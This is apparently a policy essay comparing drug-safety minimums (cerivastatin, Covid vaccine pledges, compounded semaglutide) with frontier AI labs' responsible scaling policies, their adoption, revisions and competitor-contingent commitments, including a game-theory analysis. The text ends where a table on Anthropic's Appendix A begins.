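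*Withdrawal of cerivastatin from the world market* (Furberg and Pitt, 2001) reports 52 deaths attributed to the drug. FDA scientists counted 31 fatal US cases reported by June 2001, or 3.16 per million prescriptions, compared with 0.09 for the other statins together. Doctors don't report every case, and publicity can affect how many they report, but these biases are unlikely to explain a 35-fold difference.

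Competition probably explains why Bayer wanted higher doses. Psaty and colleagues write that Bayer sought higher doses to match the cholesterol reduction of other statins, and a drug that lowered cholesterol less than its rivals at every approved dose would have been hard to sell. But the documents they quote on the 1.6 mg trial concern side effects and do not mention competitors. Competition doesn't explain the slow response to the danger of combining cerivastatin with gemfibrozil, which existed even at low doses of cerivastatin.

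The pressure came from the strength of the competing drugs, not from their makers' caution. Atorvastatin was also a late statin, and the FDA approved it before anyone had shown that it prevented heart disease. Later trials showed that it did. So launching with little outcome evidence did not by itself make a late drug dangerous.

However, outcome trials would probably have exposed cerivastatin's danger. In one group of about 3,000 patients who took 0.4 mg without gemfibrozil for nine months on average, six developed rhabdomyolysis, or about 270 cases per 100,000 patients per year. At that rate, a trial that gave 5,000 people the drug for five years would have produced about 67 cases, compared with one or two at the rate found in trials of four other statins. An estimate from six cases is very uncertain, but even the low end of its range would mean about 22 cases in such a trial.

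The trials of older statins did not lead Bayer to run a similar trial of cerivastatin before selling it. But they showed how rare rhabdomyolysis was among users of other statins and gave doctors well-tested alternatives. Psaty and colleagues argue that Bayer could have suspended sales earlier without depriving patients of effective treatment.

Psaty and his coauthors also had a conflict of interest, since lawyers suing Bayer had paid all four as expert witnesses. They acknowledge that documents used in a trial may give an incomplete picture of a company. The same issue of the medical journal JAMA carried Bayer's rebuttal, according to Relias Media's *Pharmacology Watch*. These doubts apply more to the account of what Bayer should have done than to the evidence that the drug was dangerous, much of which came from the FDA and independent researchers.

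### Nine vaccine makers and Sputnik V

In September 2020, many people feared that the FDA would lower its minimum standard for Covid-19 vaccines under political pressure. President Trump had repeatedly said that a vaccine could be ready before the election on November 3. On September 8, the chief executives of nine companies promised to apply for approval or emergency authorization only after showing that their vaccines were safe and effective in a phase III trial. The signatories included frontrunners (AstraZeneca, Moderna, and the partners Pfizer and BioNTech) and companies further behind, such as Sanofi and Novavax.

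Leaders and followers signed the pledge together, so it isn't evidence that one company copied another. It also committed them to little beyond what the regulator already expected. According to Pfizer's *COVID-19 vaccine maker pledge*, they promised trials that "meet requirements of expert regulatory authorities such as FDA". If the FDA had weakened its requirements, the companies could have argued that their promise had weakened too.

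Critics also noticed that companies could still apply before their trials were complete, as Mezher (2020) reported in *Drugmakers, FDA try to build public confidence in COVID vaccine decisions*. Pfizer and BioNTech expected results as early as October, although they had estimated that their trial would reach its main completion date in April 2021. Eric Topol, director of the Scripps Research Translational Institute, wanted a promise to finish the trials as planned.

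The FDA issued a more exact standard on October 6. It asked for a median follow-up of at least two months after the full course of vaccination, so at least half the participants would have been observed for that long. The White House had tried to block the guidance, and Trump called it a "political hit job", according to Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020). The guidance was formally nonbinding, but companies had good reason to comply because the FDA would also decide whether to authorize each vaccine.

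BioPharma Dive reported that the two-month standard made authorization before the election nearly impossible. Only Pfizer could have applied by then, and it told Politico that it hadn't objected to the standard, according to Fierce Pharma's *After White House seeks to block tougher COVID-19 vaccine guidelines, FDA releases* (2020). The rule therefore delayed the leader first. If Pfizer had waited two months voluntarily, it might have lost its lead to a rival that didn't, but the FDA's standard required the next company to collect the same follow-up data.

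The FDA had no such power in Russia. On August 11, four weeks before the pledge, Russia's health ministry approved a vaccine called Sputnik V after less than two months of human trials, reportedly on 76 volunteers (Tsirtsakis, 2020, *We’re yet to see any robust data*). A phase III trial with more than 2,000 people was due to start the next day. The approval may have covered only a small group, including health workers, according to a note later added to Live Science's *Russia approves 'Sputnik V' COVID-19 vaccine with little human testing*.

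Russia approved Sputnik before the pledge existed, so the approval can't have been a response to it. Russia may have seen a chance to claim the first approved vaccine while Western companies were still running their trials. But faster Western companies would have given a government that wanted to be first even more reason to hurry. The approval does show that a strict rule in one country leaves a follower elsewhere free to skip the trials that the leaders need.

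### Copies of weight-loss drugs

Followers can also escape the minimum within one country, through an exception. American pharmacies may compound drugs (mix them to order) without FDA approval. They normally can't sell what is essentially a copy of an approved drug, but they may while the FDA lists that drug as in shortage. Shortages of the two leading weight-loss drugs, Novo Nordisk's semaglutide (Wegovy) and Eli Lilly's tirzepatide (Zepbound), let pharmacies copy them, and telehealth companies sold the copies for much less than the originals.

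The sellers relied on the leaders' trials to show that the active ingredients worked, but nobody had tested each copy the same way. Some copies came in vials with separate syringes instead of the leader's ready-made pens. In July 2024 the FDA warned that some patients had injected 5 to 20 times the intended dose of compounded semaglutide. A trial of the original couldn't have revealed this danger, because it came partly from how sellers packaged the copy.

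The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. The last grace period for copies ended in May 2025. Many sellers then offered unusual doses or added vitamins, using a different exception that lets a pharmacy change a drug if the prescriber decides the change makes a significant difference to a particular patient. In September 2025 the FDA sent dozens of warning letters about advertising that presented compounded drugs as equivalent to approved ones.

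The dispute escalated in February 2026, when the telehealth company Hims & Hers announced a compounded semaglutide pill. The FDA threatened action, and the company dropped the pill within days. The FDA also said it would restrict the supply of active ingredients for mass-marketed copies. The exception for individual patients remained, and some need it because they are allergic to an ingredient in the approved product.

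High prices and shortages caused this market, not the leaders' caution. The copies would have been at least as tempting if Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly had run smaller trials. But the trials they did run made the copies easier to sell, so the sellers were free-riding on that research.

### What a minimum can and can't do

A leader's example influences a follower that learns from it or sees a profit in copying it. A legal minimum also restrains a follower that thinks the danger is exaggerated, or that knows about the danger and doesn't care. It protects the leader too, because rivals can't gain several years by skipping required trials. Neither advantage depends on the leader being trustworthy or far ahead.

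It is harder to say how much testing the law should require. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared medical devices in the United States and the European Union, which required less testing. In their model, which weighed the benefits of testing against the losses from delay, American policy was close to optimal, while Europe would have gained from more testing.

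In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied what happened when the United States loosened its rules for some types of medical device. More companies entered the market and prices of medical procedures fell, but severe adverse events did not increase. They declined for mature technologies and where companies faced greater legal liability. This suggests the threat of lawsuits can replace some testing before sale. That threat probably works best when injured people can tell which product hurt them, as patients usually can with an implant. The finding comes from selected devices and doesn't imply that a company could safely skip trials of a new drug or vaccine.

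A legal minimum that applies only before a drug is sold also needs follow-up after sale. Psaty and colleagues report that 56 of the 548 new drugs the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999 later received a prominent safety warning or left the market. Yet while Bayer was selling cerivastatin, the law barred the FDA from spending the fees it collected from drug makers on monitoring drugs already in use. Companies had also not started more than half of the trials they had promised to run after approval.

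Psaty and colleagues wanted an independent group to judge such evidence, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug is badly placed to decide whether the drug is too dangerous to sell. They also pointed to Europe, where regulators reviewed each approval again after five years. Some companies withdrew a drug rather than go through the second review.

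## Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and the policies that followed it

When Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy (RSP) on September 19, 2023, frontier AI had no legal minimum standard like the one the FDA sets for drugs. Anthropic wrote a rule for itself and hoped that other labs would do the same. By December 2025, eleven more companies had published similar policies, and the European Union and California were making them a legal requirement. Fewer companies have made the strictest promises, and there is only limited evidence that the policies changed what companies do.

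### How the first policy worked

Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model causes directly and that would not have happened without it. The policy's AI safety levels (ASLs) are based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model's abilities determine its level, and each level has its own safeguards.

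| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but is too unreliable to be of practical use to an attacker | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, protection against opportunistic thieves |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help | Security that most attackers other than states couldn't break, strong measures against misuse, intensive testing by experts |
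| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, in ASL-2 and thought its competitors' models probably belonged there too. It promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

Tests during training were supposed to show when a model was approaching the next level. For instance, a model would count as ASL-3 for autonomy if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks related to copying itself. The testers also had to consider abilities that someone could add to the finished model for less than 1 percent of its training cost.

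If a model reached a level before Anthropic had adequate security, Anthropic had to pause training, because someone could steal a dangerous model even if it was never released. If only the measures against misuse were missing, Anthropic could finish the model but had to delay its release.

In a footnote, Anthropic said it would compare a model's danger with that of search engines and textbooks, but not with that of other companies' language models, because the latter comparison could lead to a "race to the bottom". This ruled out judging its models by their marginal risk over competitors' models.

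The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, reorganized the levels into "capability thresholds" and "required safeguards". It kept the basic promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

### First with a policy, but not with the best model

The policy gives a lab a reason to solve safety problems, because the lab can't build a more powerful model until it does. When Anthropic announced the policy, it hoped that if all frontier labs adopted the same standard, they would also compete to solve these problems, in a "race to the top", since the first lab to have its safeguards ready could train its next model first.

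This works only if competitors are also bound by such a rule. If only one lab follows it, finishing safeguards early doesn't help that lab gain on its rivals, because they never had to wait. Anthropic's theory therefore explains why a common standard would be good for safety, but not why a rival would adopt it.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy (RSP). In September 2023, however, OpenAI's GPT-4 was generally thought to be the most capable model. Because Anthropic was then a trailing competitor, and its policy didn't yet require it to stop anything, the RSP can't show whether a frontrunner's caution lets others overtake it.

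For the same reason, rivals could learn little about the danger from the policy. In Hermalin's model, followers copy a leader that knows more than they do and makes a visible sacrifice. But OpenAI could test a stronger model than any Anthropic had released, and publishing a policy required little sacrifice. OpenAI might also have suspected that Anthropic, which was behind, wanted to slow it down.

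A company's example can be useful even if it reveals nothing about the danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that when one company makes a specific commitment, others can't easily call it impractical or premature. A company doesn't need the best model to provide that kind of evidence, though a pause by the frontrunner would be more convincing than a promise to pause someday.

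### Who adopted a policy, and when

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its RSP |
| November 2023 | The British government holds the first international AI safety summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and days later 16 companies sign commitments at a summit in Seoul |
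| June and July 2024 | Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, an American start-up, publish policies |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft publish policies, and xAI publishes a draft |
| July 2025 | The European Union publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| August 2025 | xAI publishes its finished policy |
| September 2025 | California enacts Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) |

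The companies that signed in Seoul promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The companies were supposed to publish their policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

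Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts 12 of the 20 as having published a policy by December 2025. Of the other eight, IBM had summarized its existing practices and Samsung had published a policy for AI on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The remaining six, including the French company Mistral, had published nothing comparable.

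All three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) were among those six. The nearest Chinese equivalent was a risk management framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, still recommended that Zhipu (now Z.ai), Alibaba and DeepSeek publish a full policy.

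### Did they follow Anthropic?

The other labs knew about Anthropic's policy and published theirs after it, but they had several other reasons to write one in the autumn of 2023.

The idea behind Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP) came from METR, then called ARC Evals, which advised Anthropic on the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have taken the idea from METR rather than from Anthropic. Anthropic's founders had also worked at OpenAI and discussed similar risks there. OpenAI announced in October 2023, five weeks after the RSP appeared, that it was writing its own policy, which it could have started before it saw Anthropic's.

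Before its summit, the British government also called on AI companies to adopt such policies, which it named responsible capability scaling. Anthropic replied in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it wanted all frontier developers to have one. It is hard to tell who influenced whom, because the RSP credits policy proposals from Britain, the EU and the United States.

The pace of adoption gives some idea of how much Anthropic's example mattered. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) confirms that only OpenAI and Google DeepMind published detailed policies in the eight months between the release of Anthropic's policy and the Seoul summit. Google DeepMind did so only days before the summit. In the nine months between Seoul and Paris, most of the other nine companies published theirs, many in the month of the deadline.

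All 12 companies that METR listed as having published a policy were among the 20 signatories of the Seoul agreement, since the other eight signatories had no policy. DeepSeek and Alibaba could see the same example as the signatories, but they had made no promise in Seoul and published no policy. A public promise with a deadline therefore seems to have had more effect than the example alone. However, companies that were willing to publish were also more likely to sign, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the promise.

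Anthropic's RSP may have contributed to the promise. The Seoul commitments contain the RSP's main elements (thresholds, safeguards and a duty to stop), and governments could more easily ask for a kind of document that three leading labs had already written. The RSP's effect on OpenAI, the competitor that mattered most in 2023, remains unclear.

### What the followers copied

METR's comparison from December 2025 shows which elements the 12 policies have in common. The counts include Anthropic.

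| Element | Policies that include it | Policies that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse after release | 12 | None |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that tries to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

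Companies were more willing to promise safeguards than to promise to halt development. Amazon's and xAI's policies might require them to hold back a release, but would not require them to halt development. A company that committed to halting could lose part of its lead, whereas most companies already had some safeguards for commercial reasons.

METR recorded only whether a policy contained an element, and the same element can be much weaker in one policy than in another. OpenAI has two thresholds, and a model that reaches the lower one does not need safeguards against misuse until release. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, but it defined its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own was not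 unique, an argument Anthropic had ruled out in 2023.

Stelling and colleagues scored the same 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so even Anthropic could have improved its policy a lot by copying others. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it difficult to show that a company has broken a commitment.

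Outside review spread mainly as a stated intention. All 12 policies in METR's comparison contain something on accountability, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of them no points even for internal audits. More than half also scored zero for having a dedicated risk executive, a criterion on which Anthropic scored 75 percent. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They graded the written policies, so a company with careful engineers and a short policy would score badly.

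Companies also revise their policies, and they seem to loosen them more often than they tighten them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked 710 commitments through 12 revisions and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of the revisions didn't clearly identify 64 percent of the changes, including 30 percent that they omitted entirely. Companies omitted or vaguely described 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one.

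These percentages depend on judgment. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who expected to find unannounced changes, reviewed about a third of the results individually. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, he counted it as weakened, which may exaggerate the trend.

Anthropic was the only company in Zhu's study to publish marked-up versions showing every change to the text, which it did for five of its revisions. xAI didn't describe the changes in any of its four revisions. A marked-up version costs almost nothing and doesn't slow development, so expense can't explain why the other companies didn't publish them. Openness may appeal more to a company that expects to look good, as with Waymo's crash data.

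### Publishing a policy and acting on it

At least two labs have acted on their policies. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for biological and similar weapons. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having reached the "High" threshold for biology in OpenAI's policy, and added safeguards before release. Both companies used stronger safeguards than they had for earlier models, though they might have done so without a written policy once they saw the test results.

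Anthropic also made its rule easier to satisfy shortly before the rule first applied. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision. It also lists some lapses from the policy's first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. In response, Anthropic fixed its records of such gaps but also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It judged that the lapses, which outsiders know about only because Anthropic reported them, had posed minimal risk.

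Other labs have published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its report about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI missed its own May deadline for finishing its policy, then released Grok 4 in July and didn't publish a safety report until August. All three companies had signed the Seoul commitments. They may have tested the models in time, but outsiders couldn't check the results before the public started using the models.

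The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies' policies separately from the tests they ran on their current models, which helps to distinguish what companies say from what they do. Seven experts assigned these grades in 2026.

| Company | Safety policy | Testing of current models | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
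| Meta | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Companies with better policies also test their models more thoroughly. The policies may have led to better testing, or careful companies may do both. xAI has a policy and still got a lower overall grade than Z.ai and Alibaba, which have none. The reviewers found that nothing in xAI's procedures connected its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. (They attributed the two Chinese companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation.)

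*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the results of the previous edition, which came out in December 2025. Four companies' overall grades had since fallen and only Meta's had risen, although several companies had published longer policies. The reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on competitors.

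These are opinions, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the panel includes several people with strong concerns about advanced AI. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey, so some of their low grades may reflect missing information. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that publish their models for others to adapt, because customers then decide on the safety controls.

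An earlier set of promises raises the same question of cause and effect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the commitments they had made from July 2023 onwards. The first companies to sign generally did better, but the researchers suspect that their business practices already suited the commitments, in which case signing changed little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the effectiveness of the frontier policies is still uncertain, partly because there are no standardized outside audits.

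### What happened with Responsible Care

The American chemical industry has used voluntary codes for longer than AI labs have, and its pollution is easier to measure than an AI lab's safety. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a code with more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the code required no outside checks. For at least the code's first decade, the association never expelled a member for ignoring it.

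In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox examined whether members became cleaner faster than other chemical companies. They used reports that plants had to send to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so one pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a fairly harmless one such as isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

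Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. The difference was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that compared each company or plant with itself over time, but few companies joined or left during the period, so there were few before-and-after comparisons to make. These results are better evidence that the code didn't speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

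The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could have pointed to real progress after joining. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the code probably wasn't responsible. Similarly, an AI lab may improve its safeguards after publishing a policy without the policy being the cause.

The code may also have influenced companies outside it. In the study, non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at roughly the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of critics and neighbors to the companies that hadn't joined. This would be unusual leadership by example, because the followers changed more than the leaders. The new public data on emissions could have had the same effect without the code.

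King and Lenox thought a code like this needs informed outsiders who can impose penalties. The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, but it doesn't seem to have helped much. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no clear effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. One possible reason is that the original code required certain procedures but didn't limit how much companies could pollute, so an auditor could confirm that the procedures existed without finding out whether they worked.

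The nuclear industry's code was more successful, according to research that King and Lenox cite. American plant operators created their own safety institute, which twice gave its assessments to the government regulator, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. The industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and they competed less. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, likewise lists the threat of government regulation, or pressure from nongovernmental organizations, as a feature of codes that work.

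Frontier AI has few companies, like the nuclear industry, but they compete as hard as companies in any industry. Their safety policies are more specific than Responsible Care, since many state which abilities should trigger which safeguards. However, AI has no equivalent of the pollution reports that King and Lenox used, so a similar study would need a measure of safety that the companies don't choose themselves.

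### From voluntary policies to law

California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety policy. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, and to send their policy to the EU's AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is one way for providers of the most capable models to show that they comply with their duties under the AI Act. In the summer of 2025, Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

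Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 shortly before it passed. This loosely resembles Denicolò's model, in which a leader does more than the law requires, then supports a law that makes its rivals do the same. Anthropic's competitors, however, were already publishing policies, and SB 53 didn't require them to match Anthropic's.

The laws seem to have prompted some companies to write fuller policies. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated such policies as the American and European deadlines approached. For Meta and xAI in particular, the deadlines are a more likely explanation than Anthropic's example, which they could have followed since 2023.

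California's minimum is nevertheless much weaker than the FDA's. The FDA decides whether a company's evidence is good enough, while under SB 53 each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company could thus be fined for failing to pause only if it had promised to, which gives both the company and its competitors a reason to promise less.

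A developer can also lawfully weaken its policy. If it makes a material change, California's SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. Zhu objects that neither California nor the EU requires a list of the individual changes, so readers may learn why a company revised its policy without learning which promises it dropped. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause.

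## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause that had applied regardless of what its rivals did. Some of the promises that replaced it apply only if rivals behave in a certain way. Anthropic calls these competitor-contingent commitments, a term that also fits two earlier promises by OpenAI. A lab that makes its caution conditional avoids bearing its disadvantages alone. But a lab that would rather not be careful can use the same condition as an excuse, since it can nearly always point to a less careful rival.

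### When a promise is enough

Suppose two equally advanced labs each choose to be careful or reckless. The table shows invented payoffs for one lab, and the other lab's payoffs mirror them.

| | Rival careful | Rival reckless |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **Lab reckless** | 3 | 2 |

Economists call this an assurance game. Both labs do best if both are careful, and a lab has reason to be reckless only if it fears that the other will be. If the rival is careful with probability p, the average payoff is 4p for care and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, for recklessness. Care is therefore the better choice only if p is above 2/3. For a lab that is 80 percent sure its rival will be careful, the payoff is 3.2 for care and 2.8 for recklessness. At 60 percent, it is 2.4 for care and 2.6 for recklessness, so a modest loss of trust is enough to change the lab's choice.

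In this game, the leader can get the follower to be careful by being careful first, because a follower that sees the leader's caution earns 4 by copying it and 3 by exploiting it. Promises to be careful also work, because neither lab wants to break its promise once it trusts the other to keep its own.

If the 3 becomes a 5, perhaps because a reckless lab would win the whole market from a careful one, recklessness earns 2 + 3p. That is more than 4p however likely the rival is to be careful, so the game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Both labs would still prefer mutual care to mutual recklessness, but a leader that goes first and chooses care gets 0, because the follower earns 5 by being reckless and only 4 by being careful too.

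The leader could promise to be careful if the follower is careful first, and to be reckless otherwise. A follower that believed this would be careful, because its payoff would be 4 rather than 2. But once the follower had acted, the leader could get 5 by breaking its promise. The follower can foresee that, so it has no reason to believe the promise unless breaking it would leave the leader worse off.

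A fine of 1.5 on recklessness would turn the dilemma back into an assurance game. A reckless lab would then earn 3.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a reckless one, so care would be the better choice whenever the rival is more than 50 percent likely to be careful. A fine above 2 would make care the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, each fine has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

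Assurance is harder with more rivals. If one reckless lab is enough to spoil the result for everyone, a lab with three rivals has to believe that each is about 87 percent likely to be careful, assuming they decide independently. Conditional promises can also fail because each lab waits for the other to act. If two labs each promise to be careful if the other is, both can be reckless without breaking their promises.

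Nobody knows which of these games the frontier labs are playing, and the labs may disagree. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the game depends on how high the risk of disaster is.

### OpenAI's two clauses

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

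In Armstrong's race model, such a promise lets the leader be more careful. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead of OpenAI and 0.4 ahead of a third team, and enmity is 1. If OpenAI stops competing, the highest level of safety the leader can maintain rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the leader also gains OpenAI's help.

But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously enough and is close to success. A company that thinks it is the most responsible in its industry will seldom conclude that it should give way to another. The clause also does not restrain OpenAI when the leading project is careless, which is when a trailing company can most easily justify continuing to race.

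The second clause dates from April 2025, when OpenAI revised its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Under it, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

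The possibility that OpenAI would lower its safeguards in response to a rival could work as a threat. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a lab that is reckless against a careful rival earns 5, but only 2 if the rival becomes reckless too. A follower that expected OpenAI to respond this way might therefore stay careful. In the simulated race that Fernández Domingos and Han studied, people tended to respond to an Unsafe choice with Unsafe. However, the threat deters only a company that would suffer from OpenAI's lower safeguards, and OpenAI hasn't promised to carry it out.

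The clause could also give OpenAI an excuse to weaken its safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's score is 80 when a rival releases a similar system with a score of 30. OpenAI could then drop to 31 if it judged the added risk to be small, and the added risk would tend to look small because the rival's system was already available. The requirement to stay above the rival does stop two labs with this clause from undercutting each other all the way to zero, but a careless trailing lab could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own.

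OpenAI has changed its procedures since then. In November 2026, after its pause in training, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which introduces safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough). OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. How much this assures a rival depends on whether the rival, or someone it trusts, can read the safety cases.

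### Why Anthropic dropped the unconditional pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are stricter. For an AI that could automate AI research, for example, they include security that would probably stop even well-resourced attackers and controls that bind a lab's own chief executive. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

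Its main argument is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company that popularized the phrase "race to the top" thus changed its policy because it predicted the opposite, that caution would let less careful rivals get ahead.

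Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", and repeats this in the July version. It therefore made the change based on a forecast, and the change is not evidence that rivals ever exploited a pause by Anthropic. Revising a rule before an emergency is reasonable, because there is time to think, but Anthropic gave up the promise before finding out how rivals would respond if it kept it.

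Anthropic gave three further reasons when it announced the new version. First, its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Without clear evidence, Anthropic found it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

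Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. According to a report Anthropic cites from the research organization RAND, security against the most capable state attackers is currently impossible and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

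The third reason is the most persuasive, because a company bound by an unconditional rule it can't meet has to stop for an unknown length of time. But the original policy required a company to stop if it couldn't make its model safe enough. That the safeguards are difficult is a reason to expect a long pause, and whether such a pause by one lab would be harmful depends on the forecast about its rivals.

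Anthropic may also now justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to a danger that others have already created, a reversal of its 2023 position. If it does so when the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role in the decision, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must approve. Most companies attach fewer conditions to this argument, but Anthropic's conditions only govern how it reaches the decision and don't limit how dangerous a model it may build.

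### The three rows of Appendix A

The table is based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. The conditional promises are in an appendix to that policy.

| Row | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
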